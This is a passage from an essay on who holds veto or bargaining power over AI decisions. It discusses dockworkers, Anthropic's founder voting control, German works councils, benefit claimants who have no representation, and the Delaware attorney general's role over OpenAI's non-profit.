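Vetoes can also protect insiders at other people's expense. In 2025, American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract that bars fully automated port equipment. It protects their jobs, but importers and shoppers may pay for slower ports. Anthropic's founders are insiders too, and their 50.1% vote protects them from shareholders whether or not they use it for the public benefit. The usual reply is that without a veto, the decision rarely goes to a neutral judge. If a union has no veto, for example, an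 employer with its own interests decides.

The hardest objection to answer is that many affected people belong to none of these bodies. If the invented city were in Germany, its caseworkers could use their staff council, the public sector's version of a works council, to stop the benefits system from recording how fast they clear claims. They would have no comparable right over the threshold of 70, and the claimants would have no council. The caseworkers might speak up for claimants, but they might equally bargain for a system that reduces their workload by stopping more payments.

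Cohen and Suzor argue that people can contest decisions about AI only if they can organise, which takes money, time and expertise. Screenwriters had a union decades before they had to bargain over AI. Benefit claimants are scattered, often short of money, and may claim for only a few months, so a right to bargain would do little for them without funding for a permanent organisation.

Some arrangements appoint a representative for the people left out. German works councils have a say in the general criteria an employer uses for hiring, including criteria applied by an AI system. This gives job applicants some indirect protection. At OpenAI, the beneficiaries of the non-profit are "all of humanity", and under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents them. A member of the public who thinks the Safety and Security Committee has failed can write to the attorney general, but the attorney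 general does not have to act.
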